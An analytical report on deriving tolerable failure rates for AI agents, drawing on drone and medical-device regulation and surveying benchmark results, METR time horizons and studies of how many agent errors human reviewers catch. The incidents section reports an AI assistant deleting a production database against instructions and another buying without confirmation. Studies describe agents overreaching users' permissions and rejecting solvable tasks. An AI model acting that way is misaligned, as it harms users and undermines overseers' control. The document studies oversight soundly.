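The ground risk table came mainly from a calculation. The revision history in JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) attributes the current table to an annex of quantitative methods, which models the area a crashing drone would hit. EASA explains that the model assumes a fixed-wing drone because such a crash affects a larger area than others, which makes the result more cautious.

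In the CAA's version of the table, a drone up to one metre across is in class 3 when it flies over an area with 50 people per square kilometre, class 4 at 500 and class 5 at 5,000, so the class rises by one each time the density increases tenfold. The SAIL then limits how often the operator may lose control. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets the limit at 10^(-SAIL) per flight hour, so SAIL II allows one loss of control in 100 hours and SAIL III one in 1,000. When ten times as many people are at risk, loss of control has to be about ten times rarer to keep the expected number of deaths the same.

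SORA also requires safeguards, set out as 17 safety objectives covering areas such as design, maintenance and crew training. It grades each safeguard on integrity (how much it reduces the risk) and assurance (how certain that reduction is), and the overall grade is the lower of the two. Below SAIL IV, the designer's own statement may be enough for the design objectives. At SAIL IV, EASA has to verify the design, and at SAIL V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. If agent frameworks graded safeguards this way, an untested approval step would count as a weak safeguard even if it were well designed.

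#### An assumption meets data

One of SORA's assumptions has since been compared with operators' records. For the weakest grade of containment, JARUS assumes that a drone leaves its permitted area once in 1,000 flight hours and that the system for ending the flight then fails one time in ten, which gives one flyaway per 10,000 hours. *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* (Franken, Metz and Zuidhof, 2025) found one flyaway in about 1.4 million hours, using records from 37 members of the Dutch trade association of professional drone operators and from four large foreign operators. The paper was written for the association, which has an interest in the result.

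That is about 0.7 per million hours, though the paper gives 1.4 per million, apparently by mistake. One event is too few for a precise estimate, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the rate is below about four per million, compared with JARUS's figure of 100 per million.

The data have other problems. The operators volunteered their records and would benefit from looser rules. They also counted flights, not hours, so Franken and colleagues assumed that each flight lasted 20 minutes. Still, at JARUS's rate, these operators would have had about 140 flyaways, and they reported one. It seems more likely that the rate is too high for trained professionals than that they failed to report the rest. This is perhaps because JARUS meant its assumptions to be conservative across many kinds of operation.

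Caution has drawbacks here. To meet stricter containment requirements, operators often fit a device that cuts the flight short, and Franken and colleagues argue that this device is more likely to malfunction and cause a crash than the drone is to fly away. They give no failure rate for the device to support this claim, but a false refusal can clearly cause more than inconvenience. They also report that when the association presented its safety statistics in 2016, Dutch regulators cut the minimum distance between drones and major roads from 150 metres to 25.

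#### Moving up a level

SORA also has a data-based route to higher levels. The CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* sets the minimum failure-free testing at 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II, 3,000 for SAIL III and 30,000 for SAIL IV. Each minimum is about three times the period in which the level allows one loss of control, so passing the test gives 95% confidence that the drone meets that limit.

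An operator can also use its operating record to qualify for a higher SAIL. In the CAA's example, an operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the regulator may approve SAIL III and areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The other operating conditions must stay the same, and the operator must either show that the denser areas introduce no new hazards or deal with any they introduce.

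*The Digital Apprentice* has a similar rule for promoting AI agents, but it doesn't specify the cut-off or the amount of evidence. The CAA could specify both because it had a limit for each level, and it had those limits because JARUS had started from a tolerable number of deaths.

### Medical diagnosis: limits fixed before the trial

IDx-DR is an AI system with a single narrow task, examining photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018, it became the first device that US regulators authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

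*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff took retinal photographs, and the system reported whether each patient had more than mild disease. Specialists at an independent reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed images. The analysis covered the 819 people with usable results from both the system and the specialists.

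The investigators had set two thresholds beforehand. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, had to exceed 85%, and it was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5%, and it was 90.7%.

Only about 200 of the participants had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The measured sensitivity was above the limit, but the true sensitivity could be slightly below it.

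The trial measured the system's performance, but setting the limit at 85% required a judgement about what a screening test should achieve. A system that just met it would miss 15 of every 100 people with the disease. However, many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, and without the system they may not be diagnosed. An agent's requirement similarly depends on what would happen to the work without the agent.

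Setting separate limits for the two kinds of error was sensible, because someone whose case is missed can lose their sight, while a false alarm usually means an extra appointment. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, since a system could have scored well by clearing everyone in a population where few people had the disease.

### How far the analogy goes

Aviation's numbers may not carry over to AI agents. Unlike aircraft parts, which have decades of service behind them, agents change within months, take on open-ended work and can all make the same mistake at once. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, cautions that SORA would need significant changes before anyone used it even for other new kinds of aviation operation.

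The aviation numbers also exclude much of what matters for agents. The JAA does not apply its numerical method directly to software, because nobody can determine how many errors remain in a program after testing. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crews' errors, though it gives credit for reasonable crew actions. An AI agent with a human reviewer consists almost entirely of software and a human who can make errors, so its developers cannot cite aviation as proof that anyone knows how to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for such a system.

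This objection is strongest for very low rates. Nobody can test for an error that occurs once in a billion hours, but a few thousand cases are enough to reveal that an agent gets one decision in 200 wrong. The IDx-DR trial took this approach, counting the software's mistakes without examining how it worked. Some harms from agents are too rare to count. The same problem makes it impractical to prove a car safe just by driving it, and it led nuclear safety analysts to develop formal ways of using expert opinion.

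#### Missing history

Aviation started from an accident rate for existing aircraft to derive its numbers, but AI agents have no comparable record. Drones had a similar gap. Franken and colleagues complain that no national authority had published drone incidents alongside the number of flights or hours flown.

For many agents, though, the record of the people who did the work before can substitute for the missing history. The firm with the refund agent may know how many wrong payments its staff used to make, and could require the agent to do no worse. The agent would also build up its own record quickly, because at 10,000 decisions a month it would make more decisions in a week than a drone operator makes flights in many months. The lack of history would therefore soon stop being a problem for frequent, minor failures, though it would remain one for rare disasters.

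A good safety record in easy conditions may be weak evidence of safety in harder ones. EASA does not automatically credit the good record of drones in its lowest-risk category when an operator applies for riskier flights. A bank should be similarly wary of treating an agent's record on small refunds as evidence that it can handle large transfers.

#### Change

EASA's test method requires the designer to freeze the drone's configuration before flight testing. A later change may invalidate the hours already flown, and in extreme cases the designer has to start again. Engineers can often argue that a new propeller doesn't affect the radio link, but it is much harder to argue that replacing an agent's language model leaves any of its behaviour unchanged.

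Under a strict version of this rule, a team that needed six months to collect evidence on an agent would never finish if the model changed every four months. The failure limit would remain valid, but each change would invalidate the evidence that the agent met it. Teams would have to keep older models in service for longer, find faster tests or accept lower levels of autonomy.

EASA also expects designers to plan their tests assuming that operators may use pilots with limited experience. The equivalent for an agent would be to test it with the busy employees who will review its work, not with its developers.

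#### Correlated failures

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 tasks, and a second AI model that checks its work misses one error in 100. If their errors are independent, one task in 100,000 causes harm. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, it may miss most of the agent's errors, and the rate could be close to one in 1,000. Even the dedicated inspector that Tacke and colleagues tested removed no more than half of the failures.

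It also matters whether failures are correlated across customers. A hydraulic leak usually affects one aircraft, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause errors on the same day at every firm that uses it. A limit on the average failure rate would treat 1,000 simultaneous errors the same as 1,000 scattered ones, even though the simultaneous errors could be much harder to recover from.

People also deliberately try to make agents fail. EASA excludes security from SORA's scope, and the aviation derivation covers equipment failures rather than deliberate attacks. A customer who discovers a phrase that makes the refund agent pay out will use it again and tell others, so last month's failure rate becomes a poor guide to next month's.

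#### What carries over

Aviation, industrial control and SORA all start from a tolerable frequency of harm and work back to a failure limit, which keeps each decision separate from the estimates around it. This order of reasoning is the most useful part of the method, and it doesn't require stable hardware, so it carries over to AI agents. Setting stricter limits for worse failures also carries over, as does setting the level by how much harm the surroundings make possible.

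Aviation and SORA limit harm per flight hour, so if the number of hours grows tenfold, the permitted number of deaths does too. This approach needs correcting for AI agents because companies can increase an agent's workload much faster than airlines can add flights. For example, a firm that tolerates five wrong payments a month needs a stricter limit per decision when the agent's workload doubles.

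For new systems that lack data, the FAA advises building in extra caution and relaxing it as evidence from service comes in. This will only work with agents if somebody collects that evidence and is willing to tighten or loosen the requirements in response.

Publishing the assumptions behind a number also helps. Franken and colleagues could challenge JARUS's flyaway rate because JARUS had stated it separately and with a unit, so they knew what records to collect. Sceptics can't check a 95% pass mark in the same way if it is published without its assumptions.

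## What failure rates have been measured for AI agents?

Researchers and companies have published many failure rates for AI agents, but none seems to measure serious harm in ordinary use, which is the rate aviation regulators started from. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. These define failure precisely but mostly don't measure how much damage it would do. Other figures come from companies that track how their own staff use agents for real work, though they often count something other than failures.

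### Repeated runs on two benchmarks

Most benchmarks give an agent one attempt at each task, so they can't show whether a success was luck or the agent is reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents five attempts at every task, then changed the conditions to see what made them fail. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24.

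They also tried five rewordings of each task, made the agent's tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed superficial details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An older language model, GPT-4o, then checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as opening a customer's account without verifying who was asking.

Rabanser and colleagues sort the results into four dimensions:

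- Consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If a share p of the attempts succeeds, the task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always or never succeeds and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Other consistency scores cover the steps it takes and the computing it uses.
- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.
- Predictability covers confidence calibration and also discrimination, which is whether the agent reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.
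- Safety depends on the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and on how serious the violations are.

To see why consistency matters, imagine two agents that each succeed on 60% of attempts. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. Pass^5, the probability of succeeding on all of five attempts at the same task, is 60% for the first agent and about 8% for the second. A firm could give the first agent only the tasks it always solves, but the second agent has no such tasks.

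The table below shows six of the 15 agents on the study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The scores appear to be averages across the two benchmarks.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Discrimination | Tasks with a broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1% |
| 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 6% |
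| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 2% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 9% |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 33% |

The first and third agents are almost equally accurate, but the third broke rules in roughly six times as many tasks. This is a good answer to the objection, considered by Rabanser and colleagues, that a capable enough agent will also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but no current agent is close to that on realistic work.

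The discrimination scores are more worrying. The most accurate agent could hardly tell its successes from its failures. On τ-bench, setting aside the lowest-confidence answers worked no better for most models than setting answers aside at random. Some autonomy levels depend on an agent's ability to tell when it has failed or succeeded, such as Hsu and colleagues' T3, where the agent handles a whole task and asks for help when it is unsure.

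The main finding is that agents became much more accurate over two years but only slightly more reliable. The small gains in reliability may come partly from how the researchers built the index. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But an agent that fails five times in six still scores 0.69, which leaves the others little room to score higher. That agent gets a high consistency score because it fails so regularly. The index can still be useful, but a reliability of 0.87 does not mean a failure rate of 13%.

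The safety results come closest to counting harmful failures. Rabanser and colleagues keep them out of the overall index because an average would hide rare disasters. Newer models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a financial error, such as refunding more than the customer had paid, which the firm with the refund agent would care about. However, some violations are harmless, such as when an agent skips the identity check and the caller turns out to be the account holder. The τ-bench figures also come from 26 tasks and 130 ordinary runs per agent, far too few to detect a failure that happens once in 2,000 tasks.

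Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements scale with the degree of autonomy. They argue that a person who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions can catch its mistakes, whereas a customer-service agent's output is often final. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working without review. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production, but they propose no values. The recommendation is sensible, but it rests on this argument rather than on their experiments, none of which included a human reviewer.

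#### Newer models

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models on the tracker, were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its own employees. The trial is a useful check on benchmark scores, but its result can't be converted into a failure rate.

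FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. About half of its work was not good enough to merge. If a maintainer reviews every change, most of these failures only waste some time. Without review, the damage depends on what was wrong with the change, which the score doesn't measure.

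### Longer tasks

Failure rates also depend heavily on task length. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed twelve published benchmarks for agents that work with satellite images and maps. Only one repeated its runs, three included unanswerable questions, and none measured confidence calibration. The twelve benchmarks are a selection, and many of the models in them are old, but the comparisons within each benchmark are still informative.

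DORA tests agents on disaster-response tasks. It includes an expert sequence of tool calls for each task, so an agent's accuracy can be compared with what the same tools achieve when used properly. The best of five agents was 7 percentage points less accurate than the expert sequences on tasks that needed two or three tool calls. The gap was 22 points for four or five calls, 19 for six or seven, 34 for eight to ten, and 56 for 11 or more. Even the expert sequences gave the right answer only 80.5% of the time, because the tools make mistakes.

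Tasks with more steps fail more often partly because the chance of an error compounds. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, will complete three steps without error 86% of the time and 11 steps only 57% of the time. But steps are often not independent. The most common cause of failure in DORA, at 38.5% of classified errors, was passing a tool the wrong output from an earlier step, which made every later step wrong too.

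Angelidis and colleagues also show that completion rates can be misleading. In one benchmark, an agent framework completed 79.7% of its tasks, but only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. In a case study of an earthquake in Turkey, every agent built on GPT-4o or its smaller version completed every task, but the share of correct tool calls ranged from 58.4% to 95.9% across these agents.

Retries can increase an agent's wrong answers even as they raise its pass rate. In a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about satellite data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first answered 40.0% correctly and 15.7% wrongly, and gave no valid answer to the rest. After two rounds of reviewing its own work, it answered 64.5% correctly and 26.0% wrongly. Its overall failure rate fell from 60% to about 36%, but the share of wrong answers rose by two-thirds. For a rescue team, the more harmful kind of failure became more common,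 because the team can cope better with waiting another hour for a flood map than with getting a wrong one.

An agent can avoid some of these errors by declining tasks, but its accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether it will. In another of the benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90% of the unsolvable tasks, but also about 23% of the tasks it could have attempted. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports only the two lowest of Feng and colleagues' five roles in crisis work. They leave each emergency service to set the thresholds for moving to a higher role.

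#### A level defined by success rate

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, build the relationship between length and failure into their definition of an agent's autonomy level. They break each task into its smallest meaningful steps, group tasks by the number of steps k, and measure the success rate in each group. The level is the hardest group in which the agent still reaches a chosen success rate H:

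autonomy level = the largest k for which success rate(k) ≥ H

A hypothetical agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 60% of four-step tasks. Its level is 3 if H is 80% and 1 if H is 90%.

This definition ties a level to measured results, which few frameworks do. But it leaves the user to choose H, much as Feng and colleagues left their pass threshold T open, and the paper gives 80% only as an example. The level also describes an agent's capability rather than how much autonomy its owner allows. The formula has a flaw as well, because an agent that succeeded on 95%, 70% and 85% of the first three groups would be at level 3 despite failing the requirement on two-step tasks. This could happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled with some of the simpler tasks that required looking things up or coordinating with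 people.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

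Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR data in which Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). Its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the second figure literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guessed, not measured. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

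In an update published in November 2026, METR reported that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success required judgement. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

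The 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon for deciding how much to delegate, and it is always much shorter. But both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR (2026) explains that this curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends independently. If a new model solves more of the very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at easy tasks.

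This is a serious limitation for anyone setting minimum requirements, because they care most about the easiest tasks. The refund firm tolerates five uncaught wrong payments in 10,000 decisions, so without reviewers it needs an agent that avoids wrong payments in 99.95% of decisions. METR doesn't publish even a 99% horizon. Extending the curve to 99.95% would give a result that mostly reflects the curve's assumed shape, and a few broken test tasks could change it completely.

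### Agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its own researchers, gives some of the most detailed figures from real use. According to Udinmwen's account of the results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Because results varied so much by type of work, a single failure rate for OpenAI's coding agents would mean very little.

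These results look much worse than the benchmark horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because METR didn't measure the benchmark side directly; Naam inferred it from the models' scores on a general capability index. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff give agents may be impossible, in which case the failures aren't entirely the agent's fault. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for all of such a large gap. Some gap is to be expected because benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can check automatically, and much real work can't be checked that way.

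In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This figure measures human involvement rather than failure, since an engineer may step in to fix a bad error, to choose between two acceptable designs, or because company rules require it. The other 12% of changes may also have contained bugs.

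The usage studies have a similar problem. Anthropic's figures on auto-approval in Claude Code show how much work agents do without step-by-step approval, but not how often that work fails, because a session that nobody interrupted may still have ended with a mistake that nobody noticed.

For most commercial agents, even less information is public. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four. Of the 240 entries on safety in their index, 135 were empty. Some developers presumably run tests they don't publish, but a buyer can't base a requirement on those.

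### Incidents

Incident reports record harmful failures directly, and Rabanser and colleagues describe several. Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

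Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather cases like these, but they don't record how often agents are used, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. One deleted database in 10,000 uses would be alarming, whereas some firms might accept one in 100 million. Developers could count uses from their logs, though the number of requests doesn't always equal the number of jobs.

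The count of failures is also incomplete, because journalists write about deleted databases and lawsuits but rarely about an agent that entered the wrong figure in a spreadsheet. A rise in reported incidents could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in them.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing with their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator incidents before release. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the incidents after the incidents had happened. Nobody has shown that agents with worse scores later cause more incidents, and a firm would need that evidence before basing requirements on the scores.

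### From a failed test to harm in use

The measurements differ in what they count and in how much help the agent had, so nobody can simply line them up by autonomy level:

| Source | What the figure counts | Unit | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Wrong results; broken rules | Task | None, apart from simulated customers |
| Angelidis and colleagues, on DORA | Shortfall from an expert sequence | Task, grouped by tool calls | None |
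| METR | Task length at a given success rate | Task, by human working time | None |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes good enough to merge | Code change | A maintainer's standard, used for grading |
| OpenAI, as Udinmwen describes it | Work finished without help | Research task | Staff choose the task and can step in |
| Google DeepMind, as Decrypt describes it | Changes with human steering or input | Code change | Present in about 88% of changes |

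An agent's failure rate at work can differ greatly from its failure rate in a test if the mix of cases is different. Suppose the refund firm's agent fails on one routine refund in 1,000 and one complicated claim in ten. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of about 5%. But if 95% of the firm's real cases are routine, the rate at work would be about 0.6%, or 60 failures a month instead of 500.

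The tasks in published benchmarks differ greatly from the work done in most workplaces. Wang and colleagues mapped tasks from 43 benchmarks to American occupations and found them overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of the workforce. Legal work accounted for 0.3% of the benchmark examples, although about 70% of legal work is digital. A law firm that wants to know how often an agent will misread a contract can learn little from an agent's record at fixing software.

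The firm would then need to know how many of the 60 failures are harmful, since some would be claims that the agent gave up on and passed to a colleague. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents. The researchers' severity score would distinguish the two agents, but it uses weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 that the researchers chose themselves, and a language model decides which weight applies. A firm can't convert the score into pounds or dollars.

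Errors in the tests are another obstacle, and a bigger one when failure rates are low. If one answer key in 100 is wrong, the test is of little use for confirming a failure rate of five in 10,000. Real benchmarks have had much higher error rates, as the 24 discarded τ-bench tasks show. The Princeton University team also discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file they had access to or on public websites, which would have inflated their scores. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. The team fixed these faults, but other benchmarks may have similar ones that nobody has looked for.

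AI judges also make mistakes. In one benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, a language model graded Claude as handling 55% of the unanswerable questions properly, while people checking by hand put the figure at about 80%.

Using real records instead of tests avoids some of these problems but creates others. Customers have less reason to complain when the refund agent overpays them than when it underpays them, so the firm's complaints file would miss many of the wrong payments the firm most wants to count. Human reviewers would find some of them, but reviewers make errors too. Fraud adds to the difficulty because fraudsters try to make wrong payments look right, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their tests.

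People also choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, described agents handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often. But if staff respond to a better agent by giving it harder work, its failure rate may stay the same or rise.

The same choice distorts comparisons between autonomy levels. A sensible manager lets the agent pay small, routine refunds unsupervised and has a reviewer check the large ones. The firm might then record fewer wrong payments per decision without review than with it, because the unreviewed cases were easier. Experienced Claude Code users, who approve fewer actions one by one, may likewise have learned which jobs are safe to leave to the agent. To measure the effect of removing the reviewer, someone would have to run the same agent on the same mix of cases with and without review,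 and count the harmful failures in both.

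## How many agent errors do human reviewers catch?

In most recent experiments, people reviewing an AI agent's work caught between about 40% and 75% of its errors. They caught far fewer of some kinds of error, and did better in a few settings where they could easily check the work. The catch rate matters because autonomy levels differ mainly in what a person does. Suppose the refund firm's agent proposes 50 wrong payments in a month of full review. If reviewers catch 90% of them, five get through, which the firm can tolerate, but 30 get through if reviewers catch only 40%. A requirement that covers only the agent would give the same result in both cases.

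The catch rate is the share of harmful failures that reviewers stop. Measuring it requires a count of all harmful failures, including those the reviewers missed. Ordinary records leave out the missed failures, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors.

### Why an approval setting isn't enough

Requiring approval ensures only that someone must click before the agent acts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose this setting because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script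 contains.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Even a correct refusal may not stop the failure. One participant refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the participant couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

### Experiments with known errors

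In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to write short Python functions with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and some had a "silent" defect that the checks missed. The programmers readily spotted the failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In one task, the agent's code should have subtracted refunds from a member's charges but ignored them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero.

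In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often it was the wrong check. In 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others they produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where the defect survived.

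Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied approval of single actions. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The share of unsafe requests they stopped depended on what was on the screen:

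- 45% with a short description of the action
- 57% with the exact details of the action
- 68% with the user's original instructions and a full log as well
- 76% with the same facts arranged to show what the action would lead to

The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, but giving reviewers more information clearly seems to have helped. A catch rate, like an autonomy level, therefore applies to a particular deployment, and a firm that redesigns its approval screen can't assume the rate will stay the same.

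Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. They blocked 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Some users might welcome that call, so the 60% figure may understate how often people would block harmful actions.

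Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests and blocked only 40% of the overreach. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so reviewers' sense of control is a poor measure of how much they catch.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), 12 employees of a technology company checked answers from a web-browsing agent. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each display was used with different tasks.

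People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers can't reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone, but this experiment suggests that seeing the process can mislead them too. In a follow-up with 12 people, a new display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

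Wrong AI suggestions can mislead doctors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

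*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they had been without advice. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may therefore be worse at spotting the problem than someone who does the case from scratch.

There is less evidence from real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors. The lead agent also caught many errors, and any it had already fixed were no longer there for the person to find, so these low figures don't mean that the rest went uncorrected.

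### Complacency, workload and time

Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes how people become supervisors when a machine takes over routine work, but lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research, including a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, documented automation complacency, where people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

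Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of complacency within a single session. Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is suggestive at best. But if one success is enough to make a reviewer less careful, a good agent's long run of successes could have a much larger effect.

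For this reason, the experiments may overstate how much reviewers catch at work. All of them contained far more errors than a firm would accept from an agent it had deployed:

| Source | Reviewers | Share of cases with an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 67%, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 50% | 45% to 76%, by display |
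| Yan | 34 people approving every action | 39% | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees | 67% | 39% to 65%, by display |
| Dratsch and colleagues, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | 24% | 20% to 46%, by experience |

By comparison, the refund agent proposes 50 wrong payments in 10,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.5%. But the firm's reviewers might take more care than volunteers in a simulation, who have no money or reputation at stake.

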